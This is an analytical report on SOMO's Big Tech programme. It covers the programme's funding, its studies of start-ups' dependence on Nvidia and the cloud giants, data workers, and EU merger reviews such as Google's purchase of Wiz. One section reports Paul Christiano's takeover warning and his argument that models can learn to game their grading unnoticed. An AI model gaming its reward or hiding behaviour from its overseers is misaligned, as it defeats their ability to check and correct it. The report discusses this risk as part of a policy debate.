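# SOMO's Big Tech programme and its approach to corporate power over AI

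## What is SOMO's Big Tech programme, and who runs and pays for it?

The Centre for Research on Multinational Corporations, or SOMO after its Dutch initials, is a non-profit organisation in Amsterdam that has investigated large companies since 1973. Its staff work out how a company makes its money, who owns it and whom it harms, then take the findings to courts, journalists, politicians and other campaign groups. SOMO calls this "action-oriented research" in *About us*. It says it wants to restrain corporate power, so its reports are advocacy as well as research.

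Technology is one of seven industries that SOMO follows, alongside electronics, energy and mining, finance, food, clothing and pharmaceuticals. *Challenging Big Tech*, the programme's statement of purpose, uses "Big Tech" to mean Alphabet (the owner of Google), Amazon, Apple, Meta (the owner of Facebook) and Microsoft. SOMO believes these companies have grown large enough to set the rules of the markets they sell in. Its AI work also covers Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, but SOMO names it separately from the other five.

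### From monopoly profits to AI

The programme's early work focused on companies' finances and hardly covered AI. In *Engineering digital monopolies* (December 2020), Fernandez, Adriaans and colleagues examined two decades of accounts from seven companies, the five above plus the Chinese firms Alibaba and Tencent, to find out what a dominant platform does with its profits. Two of the four authors worked at SOMO and two at Belgian universities.

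Their answer is a self-reinforcing cycle. A platform such as a social network or an app store becomes more useful, and harder to leave, as more people join it (a network effect). Its owner can then collect rent, which is income from owning something others need rather than from making something. The rent builds up as cash and makes borrowing cheap. The owner uses the cash and loans to buy other companies, whose users and data make the platform even harder to avoid.

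The companies' accounts partly support this story. Apart from Amazon, the companies had profit margins at least twice the roughly 10 per cent typical of large American companies. But SOMO had picked the seven because each was worth more than US$500 billion on the stock market, and companies valued that highly are likely to be unusually profitable anyway. The other main evidence was goodwill, the accounting entry for the premium a buyer pays over the value of a company's assets. SOMO's *COVID-19 pandemic accelerates the monopoly position of Big Tech companies* reports that goodwill at the companies other than Apple rose from US$7 billion in 2007 to US$149 billion in 2019. This is good evidence of a buying spree, but it cannot show whether any particular purchase removed a competitor, which is what a competition authority has to decide.

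The 2020 report describes AI as one of several technologies that would shape the coming decade. *Augmenting digital monopolies* (Klinge, Hendrikse and colleagues, 2023), by the same four authors, brought the financial analysis into an academic journal. SOMO meanwhile moved on to lobbying, takeovers and Amazon's hold over independent sellers, and its work on takeovers led it to AI. According to its *Annual Report 2024*, SOMO set up Digital Merger Watch, a network of civil society groups that contests technology mergers. Members of the network wrote to the European Commission about Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, a company whose software manages AI chips.

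SOMO then published larger studies. In *The real winners of the AI Race* (July 2025), the researcher Margarida Silva traced the suppliers and sales channels of 12 AI start-ups. Her next study, *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (2026), covered the people who label and clean training data. In July 2026 SOMO published a study of who owns and rents Europe's new data centres.

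All of this work depends on the idea of an AI value chain, the inputs and steps behind an AI product. For a chatbot, the chain starts with thousands of specialised chips in a data centre. A start-up that cannot afford its own chips usually rents time on them from a cloud company. The biggest cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers. The start-up's engineers train a model on huge quantities of text or images, data workers label examples and test the results, and investors cover the costs, often for years before there is any profit. The finished model commonly reaches customers through a cloud company's catalogue, such as Amazon Bedrock, where a business that already rents Amazon's servers can pick a model and start using it. A single company can therefore rent computers to a start-up, sell the start-up's product and own some of its shares.

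In 2020 SOMO asked who owns the platform that everyone else has to use. In its AI studies, it similarly asks who owns the chips, the data centres and the catalogue.

### Merger control and the Digital Markets Act

SOMO's AI work relies on two parts of EU law. One is merger control, the power of a competition authority to review a takeover and block it or attach conditions. Companies whose sales exceed certain thresholds must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, before they merge, and must wait for its approval. In Phase I, which normally lasts 25 working days, officials ask whether the deal raises serious doubts about competition. Most cases end in this phase, some after the companies offer concessions such as selling a business. If serious doubts remain, the Commission opens Phase II, an in-depth investigation that normally lasts 90 working days and often runs longer. The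 Commission can prohibit a merger only after Phase II.

The thresholds matter for AI because they are based on sales, and a start-up can be worth billions while selling almost nothing. A takeover of such a company may never reach the Commission unless a national authority with power over the deal refers it.

The Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law of 2022, governs how the largest platforms behave from day to day, whereas merger control deals with single transactions. The Commission designates a company as a "gatekeeper" for a particular service, such as a search engine or an app store, usually because the service has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and the company is very large. Duties then apply automatically. For example, a gatekeeper may not rank its own products above those of rivals, and it needs a user's consent to combine personal data from different services. Fines can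 reach 10 per cent of worldwide turnover. Under ordinary competition law, the Commission would first have to prove, case by case, that a dominant company had abused its position, which can take years.

The DMA covers cloud computing, but the first gatekeeper designations, in 2023, included no cloud service. In August 2026, the TechRadar opinion article *Is Big Tech's grip on global influence already unbreakable?* reported that the Commission had moved to classify the cloud businesses of Amazon and Microsoft as gatekeepers. That would extend the law to a part of the AI value chain it has so far mostly missed.

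### Who does the work

The team is small. Silva, the lead author on AI, came from Corporate Europe Observatory, which tracks business lobbying in the EU. SOMO's *Margarida Silva* lists degrees in political communication and journalism. Misa Norigami covers lobbying and data centres. According to SOMO's *Misa Norigami*, she trained in human rights law and worked for The Counter, SOMO's free research helpdesk for activists. Çağrı Çavuş coordinates Digital Merger Watch and, according to SOMO's *Çağrı Çavuş*, practised as a competition lawyer in Turkey before taking a master's in European competition law. Rodrigo Fernandez, first author of the 2020 report, is the team's corporate finance specialist.

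None of the three profiles mentions training in computer science. That suits a programme about contracts, shareholdings and lobbying, but it also means SOMO relies on other people's work for its claims about the technology itself.

Silva held a fellowship on AI and market power from the European AI & Society Fund, a grant-maker that supports public interest groups working on AI, while she researched the start-ups. The Fund's *Margarida Silva* describes the project as applying "follow the money" methods to the start-ups' value chains, with support from Çavuş and other SOMO colleagues. Hers was one of eight teams, 14 people in all, that the Fund backed in November 2024, according to the Fund's *AI & Market Power*. Applicants could request up to $70,000, according to the Fund's *Call for proposals* (2024), and the philanthropic network Open Society Foundations supported the scheme.

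The European AI & Society Fund's *Global Fellowship Program on AI & Market Power* (2024) gives the scheme's purpose as improving understanding of "market concentration in the AI ecosystem". The funder had therefore chosen the subject, and to some extent the diagnosis, before the fellows began. This is ordinary for foundation grants and does not make Silva's counts wrong, but it helps explain why the study focuses on dependence on large companies and spends little time on where start-ups compete with them.

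Audrey Gaughran has been executive director since February 2021 and led a strategy review in 2025 that widened SOMO's target from corporate abuses to include capitalism itself. Under SOMO's statutes, the staff meeting takes part in strategic decisions, voting by qualified majority, and an unpaid supervisory board oversees the director.

The economist Cecilia Rikap joined that board in July 2025. She is head of research at the Institute for Innovation and Public Purpose at University College London and wrote *The Rulers*, a book about Google, Amazon and Microsoft. In an interview in Green European Journal's *Freeing Europe from Cloud Giants* (2026), she complained that public debate dwells on what AI agents can do, or on loud company bosses such as Elon Musk, and neglects the roots of corporate power. SOMO's researchers already knew her work. In 2020, Fernandez and colleagues cited her argument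 that Amazon's reported profits look low because the company books research spending as a running cost, when much of it is investment.

### Funding and the cuts of 2025

SOMO has become a much smaller organisation since 2024. The figures below come from SOMO's *Annual Report 2025*, with money in millions of euros.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total income | 8.71 | 6.76 | 3.24 |
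| Government grants | 4.27 | 2.55 | none |
| Personnel costs | 5.22 | 3.89 | 2.05 |
| Average number of staff | 48 | 41 | not given |

Most of the fall came from government grants, which made up almost half of SOMO's income in 2024 and account for EUR 1.7 million of the EUR 2.0 million it lost the following year. From 2021 to 2025, SOMO ran two large programmes with the charities Oxfam Novib and Both ENDS, using money from the Dutch foreign ministry. The Dutch national postcode lottery, another long-standing funder, then turned down a request to extend its grant. Income from foundations, however, rose from EUR 2.6 million to EUR 3.1 million in 2025.

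When SOMO published its reduced budget for 2026, much of the funding was still uncertain. SOMO listed about EUR 1.65 million under foundations and other named sources, classed roughly EUR 1 million more as "likely" or "highly likely", and still had EUR 591,400 to raise.

SOMO cut jobs in two rounds. It offered voluntary departures in 2024, hoping these would be enough, and in October 2025 announced a formal restructuring on terms it negotiated with the trade union FNV. Its workforce fell from 40.5 full-time equivalents in 2024 to 30.6 in 2025. SOMO has set aside a further EUR 225,000 for another review of its staffing during 2026.

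SOMO's continuity reserve, its buffer against a sudden loss of income, also fell by about half during 2025, to EUR 480,909 on the year-end balance sheet. The text of the same annual report gives the reserve as EUR 736,207 and does not explain the difference. SOMO has lowered the minimum reserve it thinks it needs from EUR 1.25 million to EUR 460,000, citing its smaller staff. The balance sheet figure is about EUR 21,000 above the new minimum.

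The Big Tech team seems to have stayed largely intact. The annual report records that the programme director, Irene Keizer, left during 2025, but it names no departing technology researcher. SOMO's July 2026 data centre study, *EU’s data centre expansion will fast-track profits and power*, lists Norigami and Silva as contacts, and Silva was still on SOMO's website as a senior tech researcher in November 2026. Çavuş was the contact on SOMO's *Digital Merger Watch* page in July 2026. Fernandez's position is less clear. The programme's page lists him as a contact, but that list may be out of date, and the main AI studies of 2025 and 2026 have other authors.

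The team may have survived partly because private foundations fund it. In 2025 SOMO secured USD 400,000 over two years from the philanthropic funder Luminate for a project titled "Dismantling the Power of Big Tech". The Schöpflin Stiftung, a German foundation, gave EUR 80,000 for work on monopoly power in general. The Global Fund for a New Economy gave USD 47,000, partly for a series of articles on Big Tech's lobbying and the rest for an international meeting on monopoly power and democracy. SOMO can also draw on general grants, including one from the Ford Foundation, which added USD 249,500 in 2025.

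SOMO's accounts break down spending by type, not by programme, so these grants are the best available guide to the size of the Big Tech work, which appears modest. Luminate's grant, by far the largest, is USD 200,000 a year and will run out in about 2027 unless renewed.

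## Why does SOMO treat AI as a problem of corporate concentration?

SOMO argues that whoever sells the inputs to AI and controls the route to its customers will control the technology, no matter which start-up builds the best model. It made an early version of this argument in 2024, when it joined other civil society groups in asking the European Commission to act on generative AI (systems that produce text, images, code or video). SOMO's *Prevent Big Tech’s takeover of genAI* lists data, computing power and skilled staff as things that newcomers struggle to get. Companies with many users and a lot of cash already have all three. A civil society submission published by the AI Now Institute (2024) added that regulators who wait for the harm to appear will act too late.

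*The real winners of the AI Race*, Silva's study of July 2025, put numbers on part of this argument.

### The 12 start-ups

Silva mapped the chips, computing infrastructure, data sources, data workers and capital behind the products of the 12 most valuable start-ups developing generative AI. The start-ups include OpenAI, Anthropic, the French company Mistral and Elon Musk's xAI, along with smaller companies such as Germany's Aleph Alpha and the model-sharing company Hugging Face. SOMO found that 11 of the 12 used Nvidia's chips, 10 relied on Amazon, Microsoft or Google for the infrastructure to train and run their models, and nine sold their models through those three companies' platforms.

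SOMO's point is stronger than the last count suggests. Of the three start-ups missing from the platforms, only Aleph Alpha had stayed away by choice. By then, Inflection AI had lost most of its staff and its intellectual property to Microsoft, and Adept AI had lost most of its staff and its intellectual property to Amazon.

### How dependence works at each step

Nvidia designs between 80 and 95 per cent of AI chips, according to the estimates SOMO cites. Its dominance comes partly from CUDA, the software through which programmers use its chips. Engineers spend years writing and tuning code for CUDA. Moving to another company's chips means rewriting and retesting some of that code, so a rival has to offer a chip good enough to justify that work. Some of the 12 start-ups used chips from Amazon, Google, Microsoft or the smaller designer Cerebras, but SOMO judged that these supplemented Nvidia's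 chips rather than replacing them. Nvidia's operating margin in 2024 was 55.5 per cent, so it kept more than half of its revenue after operating costs.

A start-up also needs many chips. Aleph Alpha trained one of its models on 512, and SOMO cites a report that OpenAI used 10,000 for its 2020 model GPT-3. Most start-ups rent chips from a cloud company, though they can also buy them or apply for time on a public supercomputer. The cloud companies Amazon, Google and Microsoft spent about €672 billion on land, buildings and equipment between 2015 and 2024. That total overstates their spending on computing because it includes Amazon's warehouses, but SOMO attributes most of the recent increase to AI chips and data centres.

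Cloud companies often give startups free credits. The startups then build their products around the provider's storage and tools, and by the time the credits run out, leaving is expensive and technically difficult. SOMO takes this account of lock-in from the French and British competition authorities, which have both studied the cloud market.

Investment can tie cloud companies and AI start-ups more closely together. A cloud company puts money into a start-up, the start-up promises to use its cloud, and some of the money comes back as revenue. Microsoft's investment in Mistral came with a commitment of this kind. Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic, and Amazon's cloud customers get early access to Anthropic's models. An Anthropic spokesperson told SOMO that the companies had agreed the investment and the early access separately. If so, the deal is a weaker example of trading money for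 access than SOMO's account suggests, although Amazon still has both the investment and early access for its customers.

The last step is the sale, where a cloud contract can limit which AI models a customer can choose. When the European Parliament wanted an AI model for its historical archives, it chose Anthropic's Claude. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, found that the Parliament could pick only from the models on Amazon's cloud, because the EU institutions had a purchasing agreement with Amazon.

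The owner of such a catalogue earns money whichever model the customer picks. This helps explain why Microsoft hurried to host models from DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor of its partner OpenAI, and later agreed to host xAI's while Musk was suing both Microsoft and OpenAI. When Aleph Alpha gave up on large models, its chief executive similarly said that technology giants can afford to lose money on AI models because the models strengthen their existing businesses.

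### Microsoft and OpenAI

The partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI combines all of these ties except the chips. SOMO's account of it is the most outdated part of the study, because the companies have rewritten their agreement twice since July 2025. In the table, an API is the connection through which other companies' software uses a model, and AGI (artificial general intelligence) is, roughly, AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

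| | As SOMO described it, July 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's computing | Microsoft has a right of first refusal | No right of first refusal; OpenAI orders a further $250 billion of Microsoft's Azure cloud services | Microsoft remains the "primary cloud partner" |
| Sale through clouds | Azure only | API products on Azure only; other products on any cloud | Any cloud, though products normally reach Azure first |
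| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology | Not described | Runs to 2032, exclusive until AGI | Runs to 2032, not exclusive |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Not described | A share of revenue until experts confirm AGI | The same share until 2030, up to a fixed total |

When Microsoft announced the October terms of its partnership with OpenAI, it put its stake in the company at roughly 27 per cent, worth about $135 billion (Microsoft, 2025). Under the current terms, it no longer pays OpenAI a share of Microsoft's revenue (Microsoft, 2026). OpenAI pays Microsoft 20 per cent of its revenue, according to heise online's *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen their billion-dollar partnership*.

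OpenAI therefore has far more freedom than SOMO described, and it has used that freedom to partner with Amazon. THE Journal's *Microsoft and OpenAI Announce Revised Alliance, Loosening Exclusive Ties* (2026) reports that the two companies formed their partnership about two months before the April agreement. By the end of July, Amazon had invested $50 billion for a stake of about 5 per cent, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*. OpenAI now depends less on Microsoft, but Amazon is also one of the three cloud companies in SOMO's count.

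Microsoft has come to depend on OpenAI. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports from Microsoft's filing that OpenAI brought it $10 billion of revenue in the quarter to September 2026, about 11 per cent of its total. *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) includes an estimate that OpenAI accounts for around 70 per cent of Microsoft's AI revenue. Microsoft therefore cannot easily dictate terms to OpenAI. It has begun building its own frontier models, which are meant to match the most capable available. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) presents this as a way out of the dependence. It also makes Microsoft a direct competitor of OpenAI, whose products it hosts and which it partly owns.

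The revenue share fits SOMO's older idea of rent quite well, because OpenAI pays it even when a customer uses a different cloud. But Microsoft first invested in 2019, when OpenAI was a research organisation with no obvious way to make money, and some of what Microsoft now collects is the reward for that risk.

### The exceptions, and the case against national champions

SOMO describes three start-ups that found computing power elsewhere. Musk used his ownership of the social network X and the carmaker Tesla to get Nvidia chips for xAI, which later built a very large data centre in Memphis. Aleph Alpha built a modest data centre and rented the rest of its computing power from Oracle, Hewlett-Packard Enterprise and the German provider Stackit. Hugging Face trained a model called Bloom on Jean Zay, a supercomputer that the French state provides and subsidises.

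SOMO concludes that such alternatives suit only small projects or companies owned by the world's richest man. Two of the three were only partial exceptions, since xAI also rented from Amazon and Hugging Face trained another model, StarCoder, on Amazon's servers. Bloom shows that a serious model could be trained on a public computer, at least at the scale of a few years ago, but SOMO found no other model in its sample that had used one.

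These findings lead SOMO to warn that public subsidies for AI can benefit Big Tech. The United States, France and Canada have all announced public support for private investment in AI data centres, partly to help "national champions" such as OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere. If a champion rents computers from Microsoft and uses Nvidia's chips, part of any subsidy will go to those two companies. Some of the money may reach Big Tech's partners more directly. SOMO points to French support for a data centre being built by G42, a company Microsoft has invested in. "The foundations are still controlled by a handful of American companies," Silva said of Europe's plans in Armangau's *Brussels AI ambitions risk fuelling Big Tech dominance, watchdog warns*.

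The reasoning is sound but incomplete, because SOMO does not estimate how much of a subsidy would be lost this way. It also doesn't show that governments should stop helping start-ups, since a state could pay for public computers or require the start-ups it supports to use several suppliers.

### Data workers

SOMO's 2026 research on data workers examines the same companies in their role as buyers of labour. The companies usually hire these workers through intermediaries, including outsourcing firms with employees and crowdwork platforms. The platforms pay independent contractors by the task, often only if the client approves the work.

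SOMO found at least 30 intermediaries working for Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Amazon appeared to use 18 of them, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. The companies rarely name their suppliers, so Silva compiled the list from press reports, trade union statements and company publications. SOMO acknowledges that it is probably incomplete.

Suppliers often cannot replace a buyer as easily as the buyer can replace them. A single client accounted for between 14 and 48 per cent of revenue at the suppliers for which SOMO found figures. Google provided about 30 per cent of revenue at Appen, an outsourcing company, until it announced in 2024 that it was ending the contract. Appen cut its costs by USD 13.5 million and dismissed at least 100 employees. A year earlier, American workers on the project had won a rise from USD 10 to USD 14.50 an hour. Google said it wanted to be more efficient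 and would give the work to new suppliers. The timing looks suspicious, but it does not show that Google ended the contract because of the pay rise.

Scale AI lost clients after Meta announced in June 2025 that it would buy 49 per cent of the company. Google, reportedly worth USD 150 million a year to Scale AI, left to keep its plans from Meta, and other clients followed. Within about a month, Scale AI announced that it would cut 200 employees and 500 subcontractors. It told SOMO that no evidence linked Meta's investment to the earnings or opportunities of Scale AI's contributors. Monopoly alone doesn't easily explain the job losses, because they happened when Google and Meta were competing with each other.

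There is less evidence on pay and conditions. Fairwork, a research project that grades digital labour platforms, had assessed only four of the 30 suppliers. All four scored below 5 out of 10. Two guaranteed the minimum wage, and none guaranteed a living wage. Appen replied that it had since raised its rates to at least the local minimum. Scale AI called Fairwork's assessment overly subjective, and Amazon pointed to the standards it sets for all its suppliers.

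Even so, this is in some ways better evidence of power than the July 2025 study of start-ups, because it shows what happened to a supplier when a large customer left. The study's counts show only who buys from whom.

### Does a count of dependencies show market power?

Market power is the ability to charge high prices or impose harsh terms without losing customers to competitors. Nearly every office buys paper, but paper makers have little power over offices because an unhappy customer can buy from another seller. To show that Big Tech companies have power over AI start-ups, SOMO would need to show that the start-ups cannot switch suppliers, or that they stay despite high prices or harsh terms.

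It comes closest with Nvidia, which has a very high market share, a very high profit margin and software that makes it costly for customers to leave. Some of that margin surely reflects better chips and a supply shortage, but a company with strong competitors would struggle to keep a margin that high.

The case against the cloud companies is less clear. SOMO counts Amazon, Microsoft and Google together, so its figure doesn't distinguish a start-up that can bargain with all three from one tied to Microsoft by contract. The count of start-ups selling through the platforms is even weaker evidence. It includes a company that earns 2 per cent of its revenue through Amazon's catalogue on the same basis as one that earns 90 per cent there, and SOMO does not report those percentages.

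The sample also probably over-represents start-ups backed by Amazon or Microsoft, because it consists of the most valuable start-ups and investments by these companies push up valuations. Companies building smaller models, which need fewer chips, are less likely to be included.

In *Why current GenAI market dynamics suggest competition is working* (2025), Curry, Haraj Touzani and colleagues at the consultancy RBB Economics reach the opposite conclusion from SOMO. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade body, supported their paper, which is a reason to check its evidence with care, just as SOMO's campaigning is a reason to check SOMO's. The German think tank cep takes a position between the two in *Competition in Generative AI*. It argues that competitive positions can reverse several times during one investigation, but it also sees a risk of concentration where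 Big Tech builds AI into products that people already use.

The market has changed since SOMO drew its sample. S&P Global (2026) found that three of the ten best-funded generative AI start-ups at the start of 2024 had since gone bankrupt, lost their staff to a larger company or become hollow versions of themselves. Most of the others had raised no more money or had changed strategy, while OpenAI and Anthropic were raising funds at valuations in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Concentration has therefore grown among the model-makers too. The two leaders fall outside SOMO's definition of Big Tech, but it is becoming odd to treat them mainly as dependent start-ups.

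OpenAI and Anthropic also have more ways to get computing power. OpenAI can sell through any cloud. Anthropic announced in November 2025 that it would invest $50 billion in American data centres with Fluidstack, a smaller cloud company. A start-up with its own data centre no longer has to rent one, but it still has to buy chips, and very few start-ups can raise that much money.

Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a more serious difficulty for SOMO's argument. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) calculates that the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. A business that can accept that delay does not have to buy its model from OpenAI or from Amazon's catalogue. It still needs computers to run the model, and many businesses will rent those from the same three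 cloud companies. The more freely available models are, the more SOMO's case depends on chips and data centres, where its evidence was already stronger.

### Concentration and loss of control

Many AI researchers worry instead that a very capable system might escape human control, whoever owns it. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* that month. He reasons that companies train models by rewarding them for high scores, which is not quite the same as rewarding them for helping people. A model can learn to game the grading, and a sufficiently capable one might do so without its makers noticing.

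SOMO's AI publications deal with unfair trading terms, lock-in, working conditions, environmental damage and threats to democracy. They take no position on whether people could lose control of AI. Other civil society groups do. In *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) of the Berlin organisation AlgorithmWatch take long-term risks seriously but argue that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from models that already need governing. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* goes further and argues that the industry has used such fears to obtain weaker rules. SOMO does not necessarily agree with either argument.

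A person can hold both SOMO's view and Christiano's. SOMO's *Presenting the Big Tech Lobby Playbook* argues that companies use the story of a global AI "race" to persuade governments not to slow down and think about the risks. Someone who fears losing control of AI has the same reason to object to that story. Data workers' conditions also matter to both views. People who grade a model's answers in a hurry, for low pay and with no job security, will probably miss more of its mistakes, and Christiano worries that models learn to exploit weak grading. SOMO argues for better conditions out of fairness to the workers, but better conditions might also make the models safer.

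The two views lead to different remedies. SOMO wants to limit the cloud companies' dominance, if necessary by breaking them up, and to make it easier for customers to switch. If Microsoft had to sell Azure, OpenAI could go on training its models, and the danger Christiano describes would remain. More competition might even increase that danger if companies cut back on testing to release first. On the other hand, a law requiring expensive safety tests for every large model could favour the companies that can best afford them, which is the outcome SOMO is trying to prevent.

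The disagreement is sharpest over open models. SOMO regards open-source AI as important for competition and transparency, since it gives people an alternative to renting a model from a large tech company. But once a company publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies, even if the model later turns out to be dangerous.

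## How is SOMO's research meant to change what competition authorities do?

SOMO tries to influence competition authorities, which, unlike SOMO, can block takeovers. It collects data that campaigners, and sometimes officials, lack, and shares it with allied groups. The groups then write to an authority together, usually about a particular takeover or a change in the rules. If this works, the authority decides differently or rewrites its rules. Campaigners call such an account of how their activities should lead to results a "theory of change".

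SOMO says it built its *Big Tech M&A Tracker*, a public database of takeovers, to help activists, academics and journalists follow what Big Tech companies buy. Its annual report for 2025 describes helping other groups monitor and challenge these companies as a way to prevent harmful takeovers. According to SOMO's *No time to lose*, the largest companies repeat the same tactics everywhere, so campaigners and regulators in several countries can act against them at the same time.

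The other two steps are mostly inferred from what SOMO does. It regularly signs joint submissions and says it wants to stop harmful deals, but these publications do not explain why a submission would change an official's decision. The likely reasons are that the submission describes a harm officials had missed, or that the publicity makes a quick approval harder to defend.

### Digital Merger Watch and the takeover tracker

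SOMO hosts Digital Merger Watch, a network of 17 members that includes Data Privacy Brasil, the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, European Digital Rights and the British legal campaign group Foxglove. SOMO divides the network's work into coordination, monitoring and "rapid response". Speed matters because Phase I of a merger review leaves little time for a group that starts its research when the companies notify the deal. In 2025 the network also contributed to consultations on competition policy in Mexico, digital platforms in Brazil and small takeovers in France.

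Much of its argument rests on the tracker. SOMO counted at least 191 acquisitions by the five Big Tech companies between 1 January 2019 and 31 December 2024, or about one every 11.5 days, hence the title of SOMO's *Big Tech acquires a new company every 11 days*. The companies notified the Commission of only seven of the 191. They also notified it of Amazon's attempt to buy the robot maker iRobot, which Amazon abandoned after the Commission objected. SOMO counts that as one of only two takeovers that authorities prevented in the period. The other was Meta's purchase of the image library Giphy, which the British authority blocked.

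In *Big Tech's AI Shopping Spree*, Çavuş counted 25 acquisitions made in 2025, 15 of them in AI-related markets. The companies notified the Commission of one, Google's purchase of the security company Wiz. Çavuş describes a boom. The total was over 30 per cent higher than in 2024, but the pace, about one acquisition every 15 days, was slower than the average for the previous six years. The companies had bought about 40 businesses a year from 2019 to 2022, before higher interest rates and tougher American enforcement apparently slowed them down. The "AI-related" category is also broad and includes chips, data centres and cloud infrastructure.

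SOMO found that 67 per cent of the 191 acquired companies no longer have their own website. It presents this as a warning about "killer acquisitions", in which a buyer shuts down a product that might have competed with its own. The figure is weak evidence of such shutdowns because it includes websites that now redirect to the buyer's, and SOMO acknowledges that some of the products survive within the buyer's business. SOMO also found that five of the 25 companies bought in 2025 had already stopped some or all of their services. This is better evidence, but it does not show that the buyers wanted to remove competitors.

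The authorities probably already had most of this information, at least for recent deals. The DMA requires gatekeepers to tell the Commission about their acquisitions, and 19 of the 25 deals in 2025 came from the Commission's own published list. The *Big Tech Merger Tracker*, kept by the campaign group American Economic Liberties Project, also lists deals and was updated in November 2026. SOMO's contribution was to combine scattered records, check them and produce figures that journalists and campaigners could use. It stopped updating its own tracker in February 2026 and now sends readers to the Commission's list for later deals.

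The tracker also misses some of the most important deals in AI. SOMO generally includes a transaction only if the buyer acquired at least 51 per cent of the shares, and it leaves out joint ventures and investments that do not give control. The tracker therefore omits Microsoft's stake in OpenAI, Meta's in Scale AI and Google's reported 14 per cent of Anthropic. Nvidia's purchases are also missing. Some small takeovers never become public. The US Federal Trade Commission found 819 transactions by Big Tech companies between 2010 and 2019 that were too small to require reporting.

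### How Google hired Windsurf's leaders without buying the company

SOMO makes an exception for some deals in which a company hires another's staff and licenses its technology. One of them involved Windsurf, a start-up whose AI software helps programmers write code.

In April 2025 OpenAI was reportedly negotiating to buy Windsurf for $3 billion. The talks failed, reportedly because OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft would have given Microsoft access to Windsurf's technology and Microsoft refused to make an exception. In July, Google paid a reported $2.4 billion to hire Windsurf's top executives and other key staff and to license its technology. The licence was non-exclusive, so Windsurf could keep using the technology. Another start-up, Cognition, then bought the rest of the company for an estimated $250 million.

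EU merger control applies when one company gains lasting control of another, or of part of its business. Google did not buy Windsurf's shares, so it can argue that no merger took place. It reported the deal under the DMA but disputes that EU merger law applies. According to Çavuş, Google reported seven acquisitions in 2025 and said the Commission had no power to review six of them.

Çavuş asks why Google would pay nearly ten times as much for some of Windsurf's assets as Cognition paid for the rest. Google was probably paying mostly for the people it hired. If so, a start-up can lose much of its ability to compete without anyone buying it, as SOMO argues. The British competition authority has also warned that companies may have structured some AI partnerships and investments to avoid merger rules. But Google may have had other reasons for not buying Windsurf outright. Hiring people is usually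 faster than buying a company, and a buyer that mainly wants engineers may not want the customers and sales staff.

SOMO wants authorities to have a "call-in power", which would let them examine a takeover even if the companies' sales fall below the thresholds. This would help with small start-ups, but it would not be enough for a deal like Google's with Windsurf, because the authority would still have to show that hiring staff and licensing technology amounted to a merger.

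Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai shows how a call-in power can bring a deal under review. The deal fell below the EU thresholds, but Italy's competition authority referred it to the Commission. Members of Digital Merger Watch sent their submission on 10 December 2024. The Commission approved the deal without conditions ten days later.

### Google's purchase of Wiz

A bigger test came in March 2025, when Google agreed to buy Wiz for $32 billion, the largest acquisition in Google's history. Wiz's software looks for security weaknesses in a customer's cloud systems. It works on Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds, so a business that uses more than one can check them all in the same place.

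At first SOMO feared that the Commission would have no power over the deal. One of the EU's tests requires the target to have sales of at least €25 million in each of three member states, and the Wiz subsidiary responsible for the UK and the EU had reported only £29 million in total. The deal did fall below the EU thresholds, but the authorities of Cyprus, Ireland and Sweden could each have reviewed it under national law. In such cases a company can ask the Commission to take over. Google did so, and got one EU review instead of several national ones. It notified the Commission of the deal on 6 January 2026. Stolton (2026) reported in *Google’s $32 Billion Bid to Buy Wiz Gets EU Merger Probe* that the American authorities had already approved the deal by then.

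SOMO and four other groups (Article 19, the Balanced Economy Project, the Open Markets Institute and Rebalance Now) asked the Commission to open an in-depth investigation. SOMO's *Google to absorb a key player in cloud security* described the deal as one of a series that included Google's 2022 purchases of the security companies Siemplify and Mandiant.

Competition lawyers call an explanation of how a merger would damage competition a theory of harm. In the groups' theory, Wiz had every reason to work equally well on all clouds while it was independent, but Google would have a reason to make it work best on Google Cloud. The Open Markets Institute's *Open Markets Urges European Commission to Investigate Google’s Wiz Acquisition* calls the danger "soft degradation". Without cutting off customers who use Amazon or Microsoft, Google could give them new features later or let the connections to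 their clouds become less reliable, and some would gradually move to Google Cloud.

The groups thought Google could also sell Wiz in a bundle with its other security products, which would make it harder for independent security companies to compete. CTech's *Pressure builds in Europe over Google’s $32 billion Wiz deal* describes two further concerns from the submission. Wiz can see how customers set up their systems on rival clouds, which might give Google useful commercial information. And once a business has built its security procedures around Wiz, replacing it is disruptive and risky, so customers might accept a worse product. The groups argued that officials could not settle such technical questions in a short first review.

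The European Commission approved the deal without conditions on 10 February 2026, the last day of that review. *Commission approves Google's acquisition of Wiz* (2026) gives three main reasons. Google was behind Amazon and Microsoft in cloud infrastructure. Customers could switch to several credible competitors if Google bundled Wiz with its own products or if Wiz stopped working with other clouds. The data Google would obtain was not commercially sensitive, since other security software companies could generally get it too.

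The two sides disagree mainly about how easily customers can leave. The Commission's press release covers the possibility that Wiz stops working on other clouds, but not that it slowly gets worse on them. Customers may never think small annoyances are worth the trouble of switching, while a sudden cut-off would force them to find a replacement. However, Google would lose money by making Wiz worse for customers who use Amazon or Microsoft, as many do. Doing so would be profitable overall only if enough of them moved to Google's cloud to make up for those who bought a different security product. The groups' published arguments include no estimate of either number.

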